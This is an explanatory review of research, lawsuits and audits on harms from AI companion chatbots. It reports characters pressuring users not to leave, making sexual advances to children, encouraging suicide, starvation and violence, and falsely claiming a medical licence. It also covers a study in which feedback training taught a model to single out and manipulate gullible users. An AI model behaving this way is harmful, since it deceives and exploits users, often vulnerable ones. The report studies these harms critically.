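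Of the seven-turn dialogues that became unsafe, 83.58% first failed after the first turn, so a test that stops after one reply would miss most of these failures. One bad reply makes the whole dialogue unsafe, and a longer dialogue has more replies, so this does not prove that each reply is more dangerous than the last. If every reply had the same independent 9.80% chance of failing, about 51% of seven-turn dialogues would be unsafe, compared with the 28.14% observed. About 40% of the first failures came on the second or third turn, and 16% came on the sixth or seventh.

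Other research found that long conversations can make a model in character safer. Luz de Araujo and colleagues continued their dialogues for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually played their characters less faithfully, and their refusal rates for harmful requests rose towards those of the same models with no assigned character. For example, a model playing Lestat answered a question about killing someone painfully at the start of the conversation but refused it after 102 rounds. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) likewise reports that models told to be sarcastic became less hostile over time and models told to be cold became warmer.

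The likely reason is that the opening instructions have less influence as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research that found significant drift within eight rounds. If the user asks Ryan for recipes and travel tips, he may gradually start responding like an assistant again. But a user who keeps arguing with him about the sister gives him new reasons to act jealous, and the simulated users in *CompanionSafe* pushed towards harm throughout.

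A model may also drift out of the Ryan character more slowly on a character platform than in these experiments. Luz de Araujo and colleagues kept the whole conversation in the context, up to 110,000 tokens. On a platform with a smaller context limit, Ryan's definition remains a larger part of what the model reads. And if the platform has retrained its model for role-play, the default behaviour the model returns to may not be very safe either.

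Liao and colleagues used the failures from their tests to build CompanionGuard, a filter for companion chats. They found the first harmful reply in each unsafe dialogue, then trained a small existing filter on the dialogue ending just before that reply, labelled safe, and on the same dialogue with the reply included, labelled unsafe. The filter therefore learned to judge a reply in the context of the earlier conversation.

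CompanionGuard correctly classified replies as safe or unsafe in 73.51% of 857 test examples, compared with 59.63% for the best existing filter. Its F1 score for control, the category closest to Ryan's behaviour, was 0.78, compared with 0.23 for that filter. CompanionGuard scored much lower on manipulation (0.46) and disregard for the user (0.24).

The filter's test examples came from the same simulated conversations as its training data. On AICompanionBench, a collection of real companion chats, its F1 score for telling safe replies from unsafe ones fell from 0.77 to 0.59. Even a perfect filter would flag the character Ryan for behaving as written, so a platform would still have to decide whether to block him for an adult who chose him.

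## When does a character manipulate the user for the product's benefit?

A character manipulates the user for the product's benefit when it plays on feelings such as guilt, curiosity or attachment to make them stay, return or pay against their own interests. In one audit, five popular apps did this in 37% of their replies to users who said goodbye. Researchers don't know whether the companies designed this behaviour or the models learned it in training.

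### Telling a villain's lines from pressure on a customer

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships to get them to act in the product's interests instead of their own. These patterns can be unintentional. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) uses an established definition of a dark pattern (a manipulative interface) that applies "regardless of designer intent".

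These definitions are harder to apply to fiction, because a character like Ryan is supposed to be manipulative. Three questions help distinguish his lines from pressure on the customer.

- Who gains? A company gains from almost anything that keeps people talking, including good writing. The gain counts against it only if the user loses something, such as money or an evening with friends.
- Did the user choose it? Someone who picks Ryan has chosen jealous lines, but not a subscription offer in the middle of a quarrel. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which evaluates undesirable chatbot behaviour, draws a similar line. Its checklist includes guilt language such as "I was waiting for you", but targets tactics that go beyond what the user asked for.
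- Does it continue after the user steps out of the story? If the user says they really have to sleep and Ryan lets them go, his earlier pleading was part of the scene. If he keeps pleading, he is now putting pressure on the actual user. The model may simply have missed the change, but the user still has to deal with the pressure.

The distinction also matters legally, since some American companion-chatbot laws and the European Union's AI Act restrict manipulation.

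### What happens when the user says goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave. They first found that people said goodbye to chatbots in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and more often in longer ones.

For the audit, GPT-4o simulated the user on six companion apps. It exchanged four messages with a companion, sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. The researchers collected 200 replies per app and coded them by hand, with near-perfect agreement between coders. They found manipulation in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps.

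The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them, but it differs from the others in too many ways to tell which difference explains this.

Some of the clinging may have been written into the characters. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and possessive characters are common among the popular ones, at least on Character.AI. The model could also have treated a goodbye like "It's time for me to head out" as part of the scene. Replika's 31% is harder to explain this way, because the company supplies most of the character and the researchers made a new profile for every conversation.

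The researchers then tested five of the tactics on people. In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and sent a ready-made goodbye. Jessie gave either a neutral farewell or one of these replies:

- leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?"
- neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?"
- pressure to answer: a complaint that the user is going without giving an answer
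- fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing"
- restraint: Jessie grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go

Participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, set in a fictional company's app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines results from the audit and both experiments.

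| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average further stay (seconds) | Average further messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Neglect | 21.1% | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Pressure to answer | 19.8% | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Fear of missing out | 15.5% | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
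| Restraint | 13.4% | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The promise of "one more thing" worked best, drawing nearly 16 times as many further messages as the neutral farewell, although participants had to write back to find out what it was. Curiosity helped explain why they stayed, and anger helped explain the extra messages across all the tactics, but enjoyment explained neither. In a sample of 250 conversations in which people wrote back, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely. One participant asked, "Are you threatening me?" In a further experiment with 1,160 people, "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

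The harsher tactics, neglect and restraint, sharply raised people's intention to quit the app and to criticise it to others. They also raised agreement that the company deserved a lawsuit, from 16.6 out of 100 to 31.0 and 37.4. But "one more thing", the most effective tactic, had no significant effect on any of these measures, so a company that watched only its usage figures and complaints would have little reason to drop it.

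The participants were paid and had no attachment to Jessie, and most stayed only a minute or two longer. The experiments show that the tactics delay people from leaving, but not that they cause lasting harm or keep working for months. De Freitas and colleagues report no responses from the companies.

Knowing about manipulative tactics may help users resist them. One person interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) began avoiding character chatbots after learning about manipulative goodbyes. However, research cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026) found that people who recognise a manipulative design still report that it influences them.

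### Sexual advances and prompts to pay

Reviews of Replika describe pressure well beyond what happens when users say goodbye. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 Google Play reviews from 2017 to 2023 and narrowed them to 35,105 negative ones. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. The researchers read the flagged reviews and kept 800, or 2.3% of the negative reviews.

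Of those 800 reviews, 22.1% described persistent sexual behaviour, often after the user had said "no" or "stop". Another 10.6% described controls that failed. One reviewer had chosen the "brother" setting to prevent advances but still received them. Users who had paid for a romantic partner also complained that the companion was more sexual than they wanted. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) also describes advances that continued after a clear refusal.

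In 11.6% of the reviews, a romantic or sexual approach led to a subscription offer. One reviewer had exchanged only six messages when a prompt offered blurred lingerie pictures because the companion "missed" the reviewer. If the user wanted a friend and had already said no, this meets all three parts of the test for commercial manipulation. Luka, the company behind Replika, gains a subscription, and the user didn't choose the advances or manage to stop them. An advance without an offer is more ambiguous, since it could also come from a badly trained model.

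Anonymous reviews can't show how often this happened, and about 40% of the 800 were too short to classify. The timing of the complaints is better evidence that the product was responsible. They surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars could first send selfies, and peaked in December, when erotic selfies of male avatars were added. The peak came just before the press covered the story, so the coverage probably didn't cause it. In 2023, after press criticism and an order from Italy's data protection authority, Luka restricted erotic role-play, and complaints fell significantly. But in summer 2024, Luka was still running advertisements that promoted flirting and provocative selfies.

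### How a model can learn this without a script

Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, wrote on Reddit that by August 2021 Replika ran on a version of the language model GPT-2 fine-tuned with user feedback. Training on user feedback can teach a model to manipulate people even if nobody instructs it to.

Chai's researchers have described how their app selected replies for engagement. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used up to 50 million partial conversations to train a second model, called a reward model. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back at all. The reward model therefore estimated:

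R(reply) = P(user writes back | reply and conversation so far)

The chatbot generated several candidate replies (four in the first tests), and the software sent the one with the highest R. This method made conversations up to 70% longer and raised user retention by more than 30%.

Irvine and colleagues treated longer conversations as a sign of enjoyment and did not measure manipulation. Under their simplest score, a reply that provoked "Are you threatening me?" would count as a success, and a graceful goodbye would count as a failure. If one of Ryan's four candidate replies is a plea to stay, this score could favour it. But training for longer conversations doesn't necessarily produce the most manipulative app. Chai had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five commercial apps in the later goodbye audit, though its methods may have changed by then.

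In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like chats, some of these users wanted to do something harmful and rewarded the model for supporting them. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged violence, theft and drug use.

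The researchers then gave most users better judgement and made only a minority easy to exploit, with backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority was just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while treating everyone else appropriately. A company that tested the model on typical users could miss this.

Adding safety examples to the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The researchers deliberately simulated users who rewarded harmful replies, so the experiments show that training a model for user approval can produce manipulation, but not that this happened at Replika or any other company.

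### Relationships with no natural end

Some of the pressure comes from choices about the product. Knox and colleagues trace 18 potentially harmful traits of AI companions to possible causes. One of these traits is the "absence of natural endpoints for relationships". Human friendships end when people drift apart, move away or die, but software can persist indefinitely, and a company that wants to keep its customers has little reason to change that. Some Replika users report guilt about deleting or neglecting a companion.

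A company could design a companion so that its relationship with the user can end. Some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left without dying. Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion could likewise become more independent over time, or that its story could reach a conclusion. The designers of the chatbot XiaoIce deliberately chose another trait, unconditional amiability. They wanted it to be always reliable, sympathetic and affectionate.

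Jealousy and neediness, which Knox and colleagues call "high attachment anxiety", could have a wider range of causes. They might come from training for engagement or from jealous lovers in the training data. Designers might include them to make a partner more believable, and users might choose an insecure character because they like that kind of fiction. Jealousy alone is therefore weak evidence of commercial manipulation. Knox and colleagues present all these causal links as hypotheses for others to test.

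Pressure from the interface is easier to attribute to the company than pressure from a character, because the people who create characters don't design the interface. Rauh and colleagues found substantial dark patterns in all five companion apps they examined. When a user closes a chat in HiWaifu, for example, a pop-up suggests similar characters to talk to. Linky offers daily tasks and slot-machine games.

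### Three cases

Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. The sample is too small to show how common any behaviour is, but three of the accounts illustrate the test.

A woman on Character.AI chose a character that another user had based on a book she didn't know. He seemed like a gentleman at first, but later he told her to change her dress before a party, and he threatened to kill himself when she wanted to break up. The abuse was probably scripted, since the character in the book had a mental illness, but she hadn't knowingly chosen it. Because the threat came when she was trying to leave, it could also have benefited the platform by keeping her in the chat, regardless of who wrote the character.

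A user of the app BIMOBIMO had a companion who angrily blocked her during arguments, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay for more, so the company made money directly from fictional quarrels. This is commercial manipulation in effect, even if nobody at the company planned the quarrels.

When another Character.AI user went to visit her real boyfriend, her companion sent messages to her phone asking where she was and telling her, "I could be better." She disliked the messages, which reached her when she was away from the story. The jealousy may have come from the character's script, but the notifications were a feature of the app and gave her a reason to open it again, so this case counts as manipulation for the product's benefit.

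## What harms have been reported?

Families, state officials and journalists have reported characters that encouraged suicide, disordered eating or violence, had sexual conversations with children, set teenagers against their parents or posed as doctors. Most of the cases remain allegations because Character.AI settled the families' lawsuits before trial. Journalists and campaign groups have confirmed through tests that characters gave such replies, at least to adults posing as children or patients. Some creators designed characters to focus on suicide or starvation, but the characters in the best-known cases seem to have been written as ordinary romantic partners or friends.

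### Suicide and self-harm

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. During the previous year, his mother, Megan Garcia, had watched him quit the basketball team and shut himself in his room as his grades dropped, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. The family found him a tutor and a therapist. Garcia learned only after his death about his relationship with "Dany", a Character.AI character based on Daenerys Targaryen from the television series *Game of Thrones*.

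Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) repeats her allegations that her son paid $9.99 a month for a subscription, had sexual conversations with characters from the series and wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without the character he loved. Tech Justice Law, one of two legal groups representing his parents, says the characters also urged him at least once to stay "loyal" and keep away from "other women". The group alleges that when he expressed suicidal thoughts, a character repeatedly brought the conversation back to suicide.

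But Dany also discouraged him from hurting himself. The Christian Post published messages from the lawsuit in which he wrote of wanting to be free from himself and she answered, "I won't let you hurt yourself, or leave me." In another session, she asked him to come home to her. He asked what would happen if he came right away, and she told him to come. He died moments later. A person who remembered the earlier conversation might have recognized his question as a warning, but a model continuing a love story will probably have the lover say yes, particularly if the earlier messages have dropped out of its context. Dany's creator appears to have written a romantic character, not an abusive one, and the demands for loyalty probably developed in the conversation.

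Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, and her parents sued in September 2025. She was closest to a character called "Hero", from the video game *Omori*. The month before her death, she told him that she was going to write a suicide letter. The CBS programme *60 Minutes* later reported that she had mentioned her intention 55 times and that the app never alerted her parents or sought help. In Kentucky's account of the case, Hero's messages are affectionate, so the main complaint about him is that nothing happened when she confided in him. Other characters allegedly described violent sexual acts to her.

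Character.AI and Google settled Garcia's suit in January 2026, and Character.AI also settled the Colorado case that year. The chat logs and dates are fairly well documented, but because both cases settled, no court has decided whether or how much the characters contributed to either death.

Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI and its founders contains the most direct encouragement of self-harm. The state's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued in January 2026 with the quoted chats blacked out, then filed an unredacted version in October and shared it with Reuters. Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, describes a character that encouraged a user who was considering self-injury. In March 2025, another user emailed the company's help centre to report that a character had become aggressive, mocked them as a mentally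 ill "kid" and told them to kill themselves. According to the complaint, the help centre sent an automated reply promising to look into it.

All of this is still alleged, and Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear. The second user's wording suggests that the character turned hostile during the conversation, but its creator could also have written it that way. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour and could not. This is weak evidence about the original chats, because it was one reporter's informal attempt and the product had changed since 2025.

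Other characters were about suicide from the start. Shortly after Garcia sued, the news site Futurism found many of them on Character.AI, as Dupré (2026) recounts in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. Their descriptions often promised expertise in suicide prevention, but the characters drew users into role-play that romanticised suicide. When the reporters said they wanted help from a human, one character acted offended and discouraged them from contacting a crisis line. A keyword filter would have had trouble distinguishing these characters from genuine support characters, whose descriptions would use many of the same words.

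### Sexual conversations with children

Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024. One alleged that a character first showed their daughter "hypersexualized content" when she was nine, and that this caused her to develop sexualised behaviour too early, according to Tech.co's *Chatbot Told Our Child to Kill Us, Say Parents in Lawsuit*. The platform's minimum age was 13. In September 2025, a second Colorado family and a New York family made similar allegations about sexual chats with their children.

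Parents usually see such conversations only afterwards, if at all. *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, a 2025 report by the parents' campaign group ParentsTogether Action, describes an attempt to observe them directly. Working with Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, the group's researchers opened Character.AI accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15, each with a short biography. Emma, for example, was a lonely 13-year-old with autism and depression who loved *Star Wars*. The researchers registered each account with the child's stated age, except the 12-year-old's, which they registered as 13.

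For each child, the researchers picked ten characters that matched the child's interests and had at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each character for 15 minutes and mentioned the child's age in the first five minutes. They dropped 24 of the 50 characters because the replies were repetitive or showed no curiosity about the child. They had longer conversations, of 30 to 60 minutes, with the other 26.

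In about 50 hours of conversation, the team counted 669 harmful replies.

| Kind of harm | Replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | A 34-year-old teacher confessed romantic feelings to a 12-year-old |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Characters claimed to feel abandoned while the child was away |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | A character suggested robbing people at knifepoint |
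| Mental health risks | 58 | Rey from *Star Wars* told a 13-year-old how to hide from her parents that she had stopped her antidepressants |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | Characters responded sympathetically to racist or misogynist ideas |

In the largest category, characters presented as adults flirted with the supposed children, kissed them or simulated sexual acts with them. Several told the child to keep the relationship secret from their parents.

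The total works out to an average of one harmful reply every four and a half minutes, but calculating the share of replies that were harmful would also require the number of harmless ones. The researchers sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves and spent the most time with the liveliest characters, both of which probably pushed the count above what a child would encounter in casual use. They were also campaigners testing a product they suspected was dangerous. However, they published the transcripts and chose characters that would appeal to a child rather than searching for menacing ones.

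Some of these characters may have followed a script, as in the teacher-pupil romances that Kieserman and colleagues found on Character.AI. Others were cruel for no obvious reason. A chatbot playing Eeyore, the gloomy donkey from *Winnie-the-Pooh*, persuaded a 13-year-old that the only two guests at her birthday party had come to mock her. The chatbot's creator probably wrote a sad character, and the model extended the sadness to the girl's own life.

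### Disordered eating

In one of Kentucky's examples from 2025, a user was unhappy with their appearance. The character called them "ugly as hell" and "a whale" and recommended starvation to lose weight, Horwitz reports. As with the self-harm chats, the state has alleged this but not yet proved it, and it is unclear who wrote the character or what instructions it had.

Test results are better evidence here. In November 2024, a Futurism reporter registered on Character.AI as a 16-year-old and talked to a "pro-anorexia" character, one of many with tens of thousands of interactions. The character encouraged severe food restriction and long daily exercise, according to the Kentucky Attorney General. The platform showed a warning only after the harmful exchange and let the conversation continue. The character behaved as its creator intended, as did the insulting diet "coaches" that Graphika found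 on several platforms a few months later.

### Isolation from family and encouragement of violence

The other child in the Texas lawsuit was an autistic 17-year-old whose parents had limited his screen time. The family alleged that characters encouraged him to harm himself and suggested that he could kill his parents over the limits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Autistic Teen’s Family Says AI Bots Promoted Self-Harm, Murder* (2024). He hurt himself after a character had "convinced him that his family did not love him", in the lawsuit's words, quoted by Tech.co. This is the clearest reported case of a character turning a child against his family. The lawsuit ended in a settlement, and it is unclear whether the creators had written these characters to be hostile to parents.

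The campaign groups' test shows that the same thing can happen in a short conversation. Characters cast doubt on trusted adults who told the child that the character was an AI. Some threatened to use weapons against adults who tried to separate them from the child. A possessive lover in a novel might make the same threat, but these characters were talking to an account registered to a child and had been told the child's age in the chat.

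The best-documented case involving violence came before an English criminal court. On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with Sarai, a Replika chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend. When he told the chatbot that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and when he said that his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called this wise.

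Chail pleaded guilty to charges that included an offence under the Treason Act, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, starting in a psychiatric hospital. The judge accepted that Chail had become psychotic but found that his homicidal thoughts began before the psychosis. Before he met Sarai, Chail had also applied for military and police jobs to get close to the royal family. The messages are solid evidence of what the companion told him, but the court was trying Chail and did not decide whether Luka, Replika's maker, was at fault.

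Chail already had a violent plan, and Sarai encouraged it by agreeing with him, although nobody had written her to be violent. This fits later tests in which Replika's replies were most often harmful when simulated users announced something risky. An abusive character like Ryan might have been less dangerous to Chail, because a jealous boyfriend would have objected to him leaving the house.

### False therapists

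Therapist characters are usually written to be kind, and the danger is that users may take their advice seriously. In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested five of the most-used "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI for two American consumer groups, US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. They had one open-ended conversation with each character, posing as a user with mental health worries who was taking an antidepressant.

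At first the characters discouraged the user from doing anything harmful, such as stopping the medication abruptly. Later, two of them supported the user in coming off it under the characters' supervision and supplied a personal plan. One encouraged the user to follow its advice over the doctor's. In the tests, a character also said, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." All five characters promised confidentiality, although Character.AI collects chats and may share user data with third parties.

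Five conversations can't show how often this happens, but the change of advice resembles the late failures in the *CompanionSafe* tests. Agreeing with the user's dislike of the medication was enough to produce it, without an abusive script. Hengesbach and Winters acknowledge that some people benefit from chatbots. They cite one study in which users of general-purpose chatbots reported better relationships, and another in which a purpose-built therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of anxiety and depression.

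A Character.AI character falsely told a Pennsylvania state investigator that she was a licensed doctor, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026). The investigator had searched for "psychiatry" and chosen "Emilie", whose description reads "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." She had about 45,500 interactions by April 2026. When he told her that he felt sad, empty and tired, Emilie mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment and said that judging whether medication could help was within her remit as a doctor. She said she had trained at Imperial College London. When he asked about Pennsylvania, she said she was licensed there too and gave an invalid licence number.

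The state sued in May 2026 to stop what it calls the unlawful practice of medicine. Its allegations are unproven, but the investigator held the conversation himself and formally verified the account, which makes it more reliable than an anonymous chat. Emilie's creator made her a doctor, but the model probably invented the licence number because the investigator asked for one. A user describing real symptoms could take that number as a reason to trust her, though it would be harmless in a hospital drama.

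### Distress in adults

Adults have mostly reported distress and unwanted pressure. Some Replika reviews described sexual harassment by the chatbot, and one young woman said her Character.AI boyfriend threatened suicide when she tried to leave him. These are users' own reports, and no court has tested them.

A character can also distress someone who never wanted to talk to it. In March 2025, Garcia found that Character.AI was hosting characters based on her dead son, and her lawyers told Fortune (2025) that they were "horrified". The characters could hurt her whatever they said, because their names and pictures were public and anyone could talk to an imitation of the boy whose death was the subject of her lawsuit.

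### How the companies responded

Character.AI has said it prioritises users' safety, but it did not immediately answer Horwitz's questions about the unredacted complaint. On the day Garcia sued, it announced several changes, including a pop-up that directs users to a crisis line when they type certain phrases about suicide or self-harm. In December 2024 it limited minors to a smaller set of characters, and in late 2025 it ended open-ended chats for under-18s. Many of the reports date from between those changes. Kentucky's examples and the campaign groups' test are from 2025, so the early measures did not prevent all such replies.

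Kentucky and the company disagree about how much the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, knew. Both had worked on conversational models at Google, which declined to release them. The Kentucky Attorney General argues that the founders therefore understood the risk and launched a similar product anyway. In January 2023, Shazeer predicted that it would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed". Garcia (2025) went further, testifying to the United States Senate that the companies had deliberately designed their chatbots "to hook our children". The founders' words show that they expected vulnerable users, but not that they intended to harm them.

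Garcia named Google as a defendant, but Kentucky did not. Google licensed Character.AI's technology in 2024 and rehired both of the company's founders. Google says it played no role in developing Character.AI's products.

Several states investigated Character.AI after Garcia's lawsuit and identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect children and other users in any sale. They objected that the company's restrictions on minors' access were voluntary and that a buyer could lift them.

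## How strong is the evidence that the characters cause harm?

There is strong evidence that some characters insult, pressure and mislead users, but much weaker evidence that this leaves users worse off. Surveys link companionship with characters to lower well-being, but unhappy people may simply be more likely to look for a companion. A three-week randomised trial of Replika found no significant effect on loneliness. Studies of this size would miss a severe harm that affects very few people. They also do not report results separately for users of characters like Ryan and users of gentle ones.

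### Conversations that users chose to post

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* covers posts on Reddit's main Replika forum from March 2017 to March 2023. The researchers collected 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users, mostly as screenshots. They read 2,000 excerpts themselves, sorted the harmful behaviour into 13 types, and had GPT-4o classify the remaining excerpts. They counted 10,371 harmful excerpts, or 29.3% of the collection.

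| Category | Behaviour | Share of harmful excerpts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | Sexual misconduct | 16.3% | Continues an advance after the user says stop |
| | Antisocial behaviour | 10.0% | Proposes robbing a bank for fun |
| | Physical aggression | 8.0% | Approves of hitting a brother with a belt |
| Relational transgression | Disregard | 13.2% | Changes the subject when a user's daughter has been bullied |
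| | Control | 6.2% | Tells the user to leave work early to spend time with it |
| | Manipulation | 3.5% | Asks for a necklace that costs the user coins |
| | Infidelity | 3.0% | Admits to a crush on someone else |
| False information | – | 18.7% | Calls the French Open a golf tournament |
| Verbal abuse and hate | Verbal abuse | 6.4% | Calls the user a failure |
| | Biased opinion | 3.0% | Insults gay or autistic people |
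| Substance abuse and self-harm | Substance abuse | 4.5% | Offers the user cannabis |
| | Self-harm and suicide | 2.9% | Responds cheerfully to a plan to die |
| Privacy violations | – | 4.1% | Seems to know what the user is wearing |

Ryan's behaviour would mostly count as control, which appeared in 639 excerpts, or 1.8% of the collection. The definition of harm is broad, since an excerpt counted if the reply could have had bad consequences, even if the user showed no distress. GPT-4o may also have overcounted harm. The researchers found it in 22.7% of the 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts they read themselves, well below the overall 29.3%.

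They also sorted the companion's part in each harmful exchange by who started it and how directly the companion took part.

| | Companion takes part directly | Companion encourages or allows it |
|---|---|---|
| **Companion starts it** | Perpetrator: insults the user | Instigator: brings up drug use and makes it sound appealing |
| **User starts it** | Facilitator: offers to help a user drink too much | Enabler: answers "LETS DO IT!!!" to talk of jumping off a building |

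Sarai, the Replika companion that praised Jaswant Singh Chail's plan to kill the Queen, was an enabler. Ryan would be a perpetrator when he accuses the user of lying. The study assigns developers the most responsibility when the AI is a perpetrator. That standard is harder to apply to Ryan than to a Replika companion, because another user wrote him and the person talking to him may have wanted the accusation.

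The main weakness is that users chose what to post. People share screenshots that are funny, shocking or touching, and some try to provoke such responses. In one popular challenge, forum members gave Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do. The 10,149 users were also only about 0.1% of the more than 10 million people who had used Replika by 2023. The 29.3% is a share of what people thought worth posting, so the share in ordinary conversations could be far lower. AICompanionBench has the same weakness because its 2,123 Replika conversations also came from Reddit (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026).

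*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) studied emotional mirroring, a chatbot's tendency to match the user's mood, in more than 30,000 conversations shared on forums for Replika, Character.AI, Chai and similar apps. Software scored each message from 0 to 1 for eight emotions. When a user's message scored one point higher for joy, the reply scored 0.33 points higher on average. The figure was 0.17 for sadness and 0.11 for anger. Overall, the chatbots' messages also scored higher for joy and lower for anger than the users' messages.

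Chu and colleagues argue that emotional mirroring creates attachment, as it does between people. But they measured the emotion in the text, not users' attachment, and a model continuing a sad scene will tend to write sad lines anyway.

About 27% of the conversations contained extreme sexual, violent, harassing or self-harm content. The chatbots played along with roughly 60% to 70% of users' extreme sexual and violent messages. Chu and colleagues conclude that users overwhelmingly start these exchanges, but their counts only partly support this. Users produced more of this content in the first turn of a screenshot, but chatbots produced more of the sexual, violent and harassing content in the second and third turns. Over the first four turns, harassment counts were 2,339 for chatbots and 1,947 for users. A screenshot can also begin mid-chat, so its first message may not show who started.

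A post that people share as a joke is poor evidence that anyone was hurt, and humour was the most common theme in the comments under posts with harmful AI replies. Some posts record real distress. For example, one Replika user felt betrayed when the companion described sex with others.

### Are users of companions less happy?

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Six questions measured well-being, including life satisfaction, loneliness and support from other people. Those who used characters mainly for companionship scored lower, with a coefficient of −0.48 (95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25), close to the −0.47 for being single in the same analysis. Two other measures of companionship also went with lower well-being. The coefficient was −0.32 for the measure based on users'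 own descriptions and −0.27 for the one based on chats that 237 of them donated.

Heavier use in general was linked to higher well-being. However, the link between using characters for companionship and low well-being was stronger among people who used them intensively or told them more about themselves, but only when companionship use was measured by users' stated main purpose.

Lonely people may also seek out AI companions, which would produce the same pattern even if the characters caused no harm. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use characters mainly for companionship. The coefficient for companionship shrank to −0.22 in an analysis that included the number of close friends and relatives but left out intensity of use. Chu and colleagues found that companion forums shared many members with mental health forums, which suggests that some users already had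 difficulties when they arrived.

Following the same people over time can help to show whether heavy use or low well-being came first. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start had no significant direct link to later well-being once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and current use. They did find a small indirect link, in that people who used characters heavily at first tended to still do so a year later, and heavy users at that point reported lower well-being. The indirect effects were −0.02 to −0.03 on a standardised scale, where 1 is one standard deviation.

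Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link. Zhang and colleagues suggest that characters displace human company. But they measured later use, time with people and later well-being in the same survey, so people might instead have turned to characters after losing touch with friends. In addition, 63% of participants dropped out. Happier people and heavier users were less likely to return, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for that.

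Both surveys cover a role-play platform, but their well-being results are about companionship in general. In the first survey, 68.0% of the donated chat sessions contained romantic role-play and 30.7% contained risky or dark role-play. Researchers could use chats like these to compare the two groups of users.

### Before and after joining a Replika forum

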